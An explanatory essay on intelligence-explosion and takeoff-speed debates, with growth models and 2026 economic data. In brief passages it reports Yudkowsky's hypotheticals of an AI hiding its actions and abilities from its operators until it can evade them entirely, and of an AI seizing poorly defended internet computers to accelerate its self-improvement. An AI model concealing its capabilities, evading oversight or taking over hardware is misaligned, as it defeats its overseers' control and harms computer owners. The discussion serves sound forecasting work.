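# Whether an intelligence explosion needs a long period of merely good AI first, and how competition would change it

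## What an intelligence explosion is, and what makes it fast or slow

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that produces better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a rough scale, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. The idea is more than sixty years old and was pure speculation for most of that time, but it has become a practical matter because AI companies now use the systems they build to do parts of their own research.

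### Good's argument and the loop it describes

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

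The definition is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was superb at designing machines would start the loop even if it was bad at other intellectual work. Good had come close to this point in an earlier lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where the threshold is much lower and the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to work on designing a better one. Even a machine that merely helped its human designers would start the loop, though perhaps slowly.

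Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. If each machine designed a better one but the improvements got smaller or took longer and longer to find, progress would not look like an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated it as an open problem how much further a mind improves when it reinvests its gains in its own design. The answer depends largely on whether AI's ability to do research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

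In the modern version of the loop, as Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems that get better at research act as a larger research workforce, which builds systems that enlarge it further. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer's computing hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if each system needs about as much computing power as today's. Older technologies also had feedback loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. But people still did most of the work in those loops, and AI could take over nearly all of it.

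The speed of the feedback loop depends first on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates a software loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, from a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Each loop has a delay, called its generation time, before an improvement can feed into the next round of research. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The software loop's shorter delay is one reason most recent work concentrates on it.

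Generation time is one of several things that can slow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also list diminishing returns to research, shortages of compute and data, and tasks that are hard to automate. The pace of an explosion could change over time in quite different ways, depending on how strong these limits are. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip design are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own, and the explosion depends on all three feedback loops together. Progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and only later becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, software improves rapidly at first, then slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold.

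Writers also define "explosion" differently. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, reserves the word for progress that is nearly vertical over a wide range, and some economists reserve it for growth that would reach infinity in finite time. For most purposes, a looser definition is enough: years of progress made in months.

### Length, continuity and the number of actors

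Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who argue about whether it will be fast or slow are often arguing about different things. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen meanings of the term, a list its author started after repeatedly finding that people used "slow takeoff" to mean something other than what the words suggested. Separating three properties clears up much of the confusion: how long takeoff lasts, whether it includes jumps, and how many actors take part.

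Continuity is the property that people most often mistake for length. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. If a single advance improves some measure of performance by as much as the old trend would have in ten years, that is a ten-year jump. A takeoff without such jumps can still be very steep, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that has no jumps. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

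A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because AI contributes to AI research from early on, whereas in a sudden takeoff it contributes little until near the end. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* reasonably objects to the word "slow" on these grounds. Whether a takeoff looks continuous also depends on what one plots. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The curve is smooth throughout, but in the year the AI climbs from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, while in the year it climbs from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

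The number of actors is a separate matter. A takeoff is unipolar if one developer or AI system comes to dominate, and multipolar if several of comparable strength coexist. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated which kind of takeoff to expect. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected growth to spread across many projects, but he did not expect it to be slow. He has argued that the world economy could come to double within months. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares their positions with those of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and a generic sceptic, using its strict sense of "explosion".

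| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump in ability around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling over years or longer |
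| Many systems of comparable power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson's column combines great speed with many participants but no explosion, while Christiano's has both an explosion and many participants. An explosion need not produce a single winner, because progress could accelerate evenly across developers without any project pulling ahead. A jump in ability is more likely to upset that balance, since one project would presumably make the jump first.

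### Measuring the length

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to vastly exceeding the intelligence of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. This scale is hard to apply because, as the researcher Tobias Baumann has objected, AI is likely to pass people in some fields long before others, so there may be no moment at which it is "human-level".

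Christiano avoids that problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. World output now takes about 25 years to double. A four-year doubling means growth of roughly 19 percent a year, far faster than the modern world economy has ever grown. The historical record suggests that a slower doubling would come first. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when output doubled over some period without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

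But the criterion concerns the order in which growth rates arrive, so a very steep curve can satisfy it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the reasoning. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. Set human output at 1 and start AI output at 1/81, or about one percent of it. After four years, AI output has reached 1 and the total has grown from just over 1 to 2. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. In the fifth year, AI output grows from 1 to 3 and the total doubles from 2 to 4. The four-year doubling came first, so this is a slow takeoff, even though AI output went from about one percent of human output to three times human output in five years.

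World output may also be a poor measure of what AI can do. Yudkowsky objects that growth figures could barely change before a catastrophe, because regulators could keep useful systems off the market or a deceptive AI could hide its abilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the interval by milestones in AI ability instead. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff, and ends with AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the interval at 1.5 years at full speed, meaning as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing things down. The authors offered this number "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has since used it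 as the takeoff period in an economic model of regulation.

Simulations in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave widely different results. In some runs, superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) arrived only months after AI research was fully automated. In others, the acceleration faded and needed more compute to resume. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60 percent chance within three. The project revised the model in 2026 to include the training runs that software improvements require, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

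These measures start and end at different points, so it is easy to compare them wrongly. Bostrom starts measuring at about human level, near the end of the AI Futures Project's interval. Progress from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts could take 18 months and still be followed by a takeoff that Bostrom would call fast.

### Three claims about merely good AI

Intermediate AI can do a useful share of AI research but not all of it. People who say an intelligence explosion needs a long period of intermediate AI may mean that this period comes before an explosion, that it lasts a long time, or that an explosion could not happen without it. An argument for one of these claims is often taken as an argument for all three.

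The claim about order is the best supported. In Christiano's version, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it, because a cruder version of a thing is generally easier to build. Events have largely supported this. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them but still fail at some research debugging that experienced people can do.

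Even if intermediate AI must come first, that does not determine how long the period lasts. Intermediate AI tends to shorten this period, because it speeds up the research that will replace it. Davidson estimates three years and the AI Futures Project estimates 18 months for a transition that includes a good deal of intermediate AI, and neither estimate leaves legislatures much time to act. The period could still last far longer if strong constraints slow the feedback loop, and we would have to measure those constraints to find out.

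The claim about necessity is harder to test, because it concerns what would have happened without intermediate AI. Airships carried paying passengers before aeroplanes did, but aeroplanes did not need airships. Good's argument includes no stage of half-capable machines. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes several ways in which AI could skip the middle range of ability. Some technologies are useless until the last part is in place. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain that was 99 percent finished would presumably have far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities. Alternatively, very few breakthroughs might remain, so that the last one would bring most of the progress. If human researchers could have built a fully capable AI researcher in one of these ways, the loop would have started without intermediate AI. Intermediate AI may well bring that point much closer,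 but that would make it helpful rather than necessary.

So intermediate AI can come first while the other two claims are false. Suppose AI automates coding in January and the rest of AI research by that December. Intermediate AI comes first, but it lasts less than a year, and nothing in the example shows that it was necessary. A long period of intermediate AI also doesn't guarantee an explosion, since the loop may be too weak to sustain one.

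Several developers, in more than one country, are running this loop, although the discussion so far has assumed only one. Rivalry divides effort, because each developer has only part of the world's compute and talent and will repeat some of the others' experiments. It also spreads results, since a follower can hire the leader's staff, steal its methods or train a model on the outputs of the leader's model. A developer that fears coming second has reason to put more resources into speed and fewer into caution. Rivalry can also provoke an attack if a state believes that a rival's explosion would turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

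## The argument that weaker AI must come first

Many people expect the world to live with powerful but limited AI well before any intelligence explosion. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone builds it earlier.
2. An AI slightly worse than an overwhelmingly powerful one would change the world almost as much.
3. Progress in AI comes from many small improvements by many people, so no single discovery can carry one project from weakness to dominance.
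4. People and weaker AI will have made the easy improvements before any AI matches the best human researchers.

Christiano argued for the first two in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in a chat transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Hanson defended the third in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky that makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013; "foom" is slang for a sudden explosion). The fourth comes up in both debates.

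### A slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

Christiano thinks someone will build and use the weaker version because it would be very profitable. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have paid for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and its owner would have made enormous profits for six months. Investors are unlikely to pass that up. Christiano applied the same reasoning to general problem-solving ability. If generality is very useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so AI should become general while it is still weak.

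Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but he denies that a nearly finished design has nearly the full effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction at the University of Chicago, almost the same pile of uranium was producing no useful power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew a little more slowly. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI methods by Yudkowsky's reckoning, but it still broke the trend in playing strength.

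A weaker AI might also have a reason to do less than it could. Yudkowsky imagines one that could hide 95 percent of anything it did from its operators, but takes no action because they would still catch it. A later version acts because it is sure it can hide everything. The AI's behaviour therefore changes suddenly even though its ability to hide improves gradually.

These examples show that the second premise doesn't always hold. They don't show how often it fails, because Yudkowsky chose them for being sudden, just as Christiano chose chess engines, ships and computers for being gradual. Astral Codex Ten calls this habit "reference class tennis" and says both men do it. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

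### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps in past technological progress instead of relying on analogies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) covers 37 technological trends, including building height, bridge span and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. They called an event a discontinuity if it brought at least ten years' worth of progress at the old rate, and a large one if it brought more than a hundred. Grace then judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

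Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the data were too noisy, short or patchy to support firm conclusions.

About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and had offered a bounty for suggestions, so Grace points out that this figure is at best an upper limit for an arbitrary trend. The same selection helps Christiano's argument, because even in a collection assembled to find jumps, two thirds of the trends had no large, robust one, and such jumps supplied only about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. Grace nevertheless concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought.

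Some of the jumps came from smooth progress. Aircraft got faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles or cross in stages. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump. AI research could easily have a similar threshold if AI gets a little better at every part of a researcher's job each year but can't replace the researcher until it can do all of them.

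The size of a jump also depends on which trend one expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. Likewise, an intelligence explosion would be a huge discontinuity to someone who expected AI to keep improving at a constant rate, but might not be one to someone who had allowed for the feedback loop.

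Atomic bombs are the clearest evidence against Christiano's argument. The power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945. Yet the study found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The only two AI trends in the collection, chess strength and image recognition, had no substantial jumps either, although two narrow measures are weak evidence about AI that can do research.

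### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the chimpanzee, which by his estimate has at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten applies this example to AI timelines. Humans and chimps last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. If AI development followed evolution in proportion, AI would be about as useful as a chimp until a year before it matched people. The essay acknowledges that this comparison is very forced.

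Christiano replied that evolution selected chimps for surviving and breeding, not for doing science or designing tools, so a small change that would have made them far better scientists could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and would pick up such a change early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before setting up a sales department, and whose sales then leap overnight only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

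Yudkowsky thinks this overlooks the evidence from human evolution. Natural selection adds genes slowly and only a few at a time. If a modest number of changes to an ape produced a creature that could master metallurgy and nuclear physics, then small changes to a mind can greatly broaden its abilities, and AI developers might come across such changes too. It seems right that there is such a steep step somewhere among possible minds, but this doesn't show that AI developers will reach it before they have built anything else of much use.

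On that narrower point, events since 2021 favour Christiano. AI partway to human ability was not like a chimp. Language models were useful for writing and programming for years while they failed at things most people find easy. Yudkowsky saw the start of this. In his published chats with Christiano, he described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", and he allowed that systems other than humanlike ones might come first and "hang around for a few years". He added, correctly, that this would make the humanlike kind no less possible, but he still conceded the order of events.

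The human case may also have been less sudden than it looks. Hanson argues in Hanson and Yudkowsky that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but made their capacity to do so grow faster. He credits culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough language and enough contact between groups to build on it. If he is right, the split from the apes changed the growth rate first, and the great effects came much later. In technology, though, sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with discontinuities. Fifteen of the trends in Grace had such a change, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity.

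### Many small improvements

In 2008, Hanson argued against a "local" explosion, in which one small project outgrows everyone else. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its own tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He suggested that the closest real example was the team of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better computer tools faster. But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small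 ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

In 2014, Hanson extended this to intelligence itself on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He takes "intelligence" to be a name for doing many mental tasks well, each of which draws on many specialised parts, so there is no one place to improve it. A project would need better versions of thousands of parts to out-innovate the rest of the world. Better software helps everyone write better software, so a feedback loop would put one project ahead only if the loop were far stronger inside the project than outside. Hanson compares believers in a single decisive breakthrough to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines it as a single object that a blacksmith could forge.

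Hanson has held to this view. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen objections from one of Hanson's books, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, and that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. In a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson puts the chance of one AI growing explosively while its goals change at much less than one percent. He reasons that three things are rare: advances that come in very large jumps, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent overstates the case somewhat, because a project would be especially likely to try to keep a sudden, broad advance secret.

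Yudkowsky thought intelligence consisted of a few major systems working together rather than many small ones. He expected the first real AI to be a research prototype. In a live debate in 2011, he told Hanson that success depended on good methods and well-chosen people, and that adding more people or computers would not solve the problem.

Neither view has clearly been proved right since. The leading developers employ thousands of researchers and train their models on enormous amounts of hardware, much as Hanson's view would suggest. But Hanson also wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", because people were so slow at writing the necessary parts. Developers avoided this problem by training large models on huge bodies of text, which gave the models a wide range of skills without anyone writing a separate part for each.

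Hanson's argument about small improvements is mainly about who takes part in an explosion. Improvements that spread among developers could speed all of them up, and Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast worldwide. Even if he is entirely right, a long period of merely good AI follows only if the thousands of small improvements take a long time to make. They would take people a long time, but millions of AI researchers might make them quickly.

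### Easy improvements and critical thresholds

The first AI to match human researchers can be expected to find the easy gains taken, because people using weaker AI will already have searched for improvements to the methods it works on. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* describes the possibilities with a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each kind of work that goes into building the next AI. At the bottom of a curve, AI is too weak to help. In the middle, it gets back more intelligence than it puts in, and at the top, further improvements become very hard to find. Fairly weak AI can climb some of the curves, while others need more intelligence. If weak AI can do most of the kinds of work, mainly difficult improvements will be left for human-level AI. But if AI can do many of them only when it is near human level, it will still have plenty of easy improvements to find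 at that point, and progress could surge.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical of current systems. It accepts that AI is making much of AI research easier and that self-improvement is real, but it considers the problems in scaling up language model training formidable and does not expect a fast takeoff.

In 2008 Yudkowsky objected that nobody had explained why the easy improvements should run out around human level. Evolution designed the human brain without foresight, and the brain makes well-documented errors of reasoning. He thought that just eliminating the time scientists spend on red herrings, silly ideas and the like would speed up the thinking in science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that being able to tell that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. They were partly addressing different questions, since there can be a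 lot of room for improvement above human level even if each step is very hard, and how hard the steps are is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, arguing that a tiny change in a feedback loop's design can completely change the outcome. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A chain reaction dies out if this factor is 0.999 and grows if it is 1.001.

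However, crossing the threshold produces a sudden explosion only if the factor goes well beyond 1 or the generations are very short. At a factor of 0.999, one neutron leads on average to a total of 1,000 before the chain ends. At 1.001, the chain can continue indefinitely, but the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double. That is a short time in a reactor, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took the three months that Forethought gives for training a leading model, one doubling would take about 173 years.

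Yudkowsky did suggest how the factor might jump. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and each later one also runs on the extra hardware. The scenario suited a time when people expected AI to begin in a small laboratory. Leading systems now start out in some of the world's largest data centres, so there is no longer ten thousand times as much hardware for them to seize.

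### From order to duration

None of the replies refutes the claim that weaker AI comes first. Yudkowsky himself told Hanson to expect "some number of years" of work to bring an AI up to the critical point. But the argument includes no estimate of how long the weaker AI will be around.

"Slightly worse" describes a difference in ability, and converting it into time requires knowing how fast ability grows. Suppose ability grows exponentially, by a factor of *g* each year. An AI weaker by a factor of *R* then arrives ln *R* / ln *g* years earlier. If ability grows tenfold in a decade, an AI half as capable arrives three years earlier. If it grows tenfold in a year, the gap is less than four months, and if it grows tenfold in a month, the gap is nine days. Growth is smooth in all three cases. If the weaker AI speeds up research, the gaps shrink as ability grows.

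Christiano's own example of the investors gives the weaker AI a head start of only six months. He thought years, rather than months, would probably separate AI capable of producing 50 percent annual growth from AI capable of 100 percent, but that was a judgement about the pace of progress, and one can accept everything he says about continuity without sharing it. Yudkowsky's much shorter figures are no better grounded, because they rest only on an analogy between two processes that move at different speeds. He noted that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, called that an eyeblink by evolution's standards, and concluded that mediocre self-improvement might precede the great kind by a month, or possibly an hour.

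When pressed, the two sides of the older debate came closer than their reputations suggest. Yudkowsky said that an explosion lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it, but Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years.

### The economy in 2026

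Christiano stated his prediction in terms of economic growth, so anyone can track it against world output. He expects output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expects it to double over eight years, which takes growth of about 9 percent a year, before it first doubles in two.

Nothing like that is happening yet. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Four years at that rate would add about 18 percent, whereas doubling in four years requires 19 percent every year. Consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI build-out both contributed to the upward revision, but that investment is spending on AI, not the result of using it. Output per hour in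 nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in that quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). At that pace it would take 33 years to double. These figures cover only the US, and Christiano's criterion concerns the world. But several of the leading AI companies are American, so a transformation of the world economy by AI ought to be visible there fairly early.

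Meanwhile, capable precursors have arrived. People use AI widely at work and at home, and it writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. This supports Christiano's first premise, but economic growth still looks ordinary, which casts some doubt on the second. How much doubt depends on how far today's AI is from the kind that could set off an explosion. If it is close, AI only slightly worse than overwhelming has not visibly changed growth, and the second premise is wrong or at least needs to allow for a long delay. If it is far, today's systems are not the slightly worse AI that Christiano had in mind, and the premise has not yet been tested.

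Yudkowsky had predicted something like the present figures. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly ended the world, largely because regulation would keep weaker AI out of the economy. Astral Codex Ten reports that he seriously thinks the world could end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. In the chats with Christiano, he argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval and production take nearly all the time. He added that if governments wanted to double output, they could already open their borders and let people build houses.

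The 2026 figures fit this forecast, but they also fit less dramatic ones. Companies may need years to reorganise around a new tool, and many jobs include tasks that AI still can't do. Regulation is a poor explanation for software, since most programs don't need a regulator's approval, yet no doubling of output is in sight even though AI has changed programming more than almost any other work. The US economy also grew faster than 4 percent in many quarters before modern AI existed, so growth near Yudkowsky's 5 percent is weak evidence for the rest of his forecast.

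The figures also don't rule out the slow takeoff that Christiano predicted, even if an explosion is only a few years away. Suppose world output grows by 3 percent in each of two years, then by 30 percent and then by 50 percent. It has more than doubled in four years without doubling in any one of them, yet growth looked normal for the first two years. A one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would refute Christiano's prediction. The historical record that AI Impacts examined includes one period that came close to this pattern, at a far slower pace, in the 300 years after 1300, but it followed two centuries in which output had fallen.

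An explosion in AI research would also show up late in growth figures. A hospital or a construction firm may take years to make good use of a new AI system, but the company that built it can use it to help build the next one as soon as it runs.

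## How AI that helps with research speeds up its own successors

Most models of an intelligence explosion start with full automation, in which AI does all the research, because it is the easiest case to calculate. Intermediate AI is harder to model because people still do part of the work, but the same equation covers it with a small change.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. In the form that Chan and colleagues apply to AI, it is

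dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast that quality rises, and E is the amount of research labour. Quality usually means efficiency. If developers need a third as much compute as a year ago to train an equally good system, A has tripled.

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to labour. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.7, doubling the researchers makes it only about 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and some tasks must be done in sequence. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as the total grows.

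While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A. Suppose better software lets each AI researcher run on half as much compute. The same data centres can then run twice as many of them, so doubling A doubles E. If the improvement instead makes each AI more capable, the link is less certain, and Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour still rises in proportion.

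Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality (c is another constant):

(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. In a fully automated loop, the growth rate rises as the software improves if r is above 1, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1. If r is below 1, every improvement still adds labour, but ideas get harder to find faster than the labour grows, so progress slows.

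With an r of 0.7, the explosion that Good expected never happens, even though AI does every part of the research.

The equation leaves out increases in each AI researcher's intelligence, which Good cared about. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", with more and more AI researchers of the same ability. Real AI developers could also make each researcher smarter, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound. But how intelligence translates into research output remains unmodelled, and it could matter a great deal, since no number of copies of a very weak AI would make a good research team.

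### Estimating r

Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles, so if quality quadruples, r is 2. No fully automated laboratory exists in which to measure r, so Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it from research that people did. They used the number of published papers in a field as the input and existing estimates of how fast its software became more efficient as the output.

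Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which the loop would fade. Such wide ranges are unsurprising, because Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year series.

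Ho and Whitfill tried a second method on OpenAI's figures from late 2022 onwards. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that training efficiency improved threefold a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs, both on a logarithmic scale, gives an r of about 0.96. But Chan and colleagues cite evidence that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. Using that rate in the same formula raises r to about 1.6, so the two estimates of software progress put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

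The true value of r may well be higher than these methods suggest. Researchers on language models borrow ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. Companies also draw on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at the companies themselves. If the full research input grew more slowly than the measured part, each doubling of input produced more progress, and r is higher. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates cover only the first stage of training, leaving out later training and the software that lets models use tools.

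Other considerations suggest that these estimates are too high. Compute grew very quickly during the years that supplied the data, and some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, has a large advantage over older designs when trained with a lot of compute, but a fairly small one otherwise. An estimate that attributes all of those gains to researchers will overstate what the same researchers could do with a fixed stock of hardware. Ho and Whitfill modelled one such case, in which labour keeps growing but compute does not, and labour can only partly make up for the lack of compute. In that case, all their estimates fall by two thirds, to below 1.

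The equation may also fail at such speeds. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, while an automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so under it a large enough workforce would finish any amount of research immediately, but real researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a variant in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra labour can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are harder to estimate.

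This evidence makes an r above 1 plausible, and perhaps more likely than not for language models if compute isn't a bottleneck. But the evidence is not nearly strong enough to rule out an r of 0.7.

### What r means in months

Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a timetable. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is today's pace. The second then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

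If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, each doubling instead takes 23 percent longer than the last. The table compares these two cases with two others, all with a first doubling of 4.5 months. Nine doublings make the software about 500 times as efficient.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | About 2 weeks | 17 months |
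| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% as long | About 4 weeks | 21 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same | 4.5 months | 40 months |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% as long | About 2 years | 9 years |

The first two rows have the same r but different speeds, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. With λ capped at 1 and the same ratio, a tenfold speed-up takes 12 doublings and about 23 months, which is slower than 17 months but still fast.

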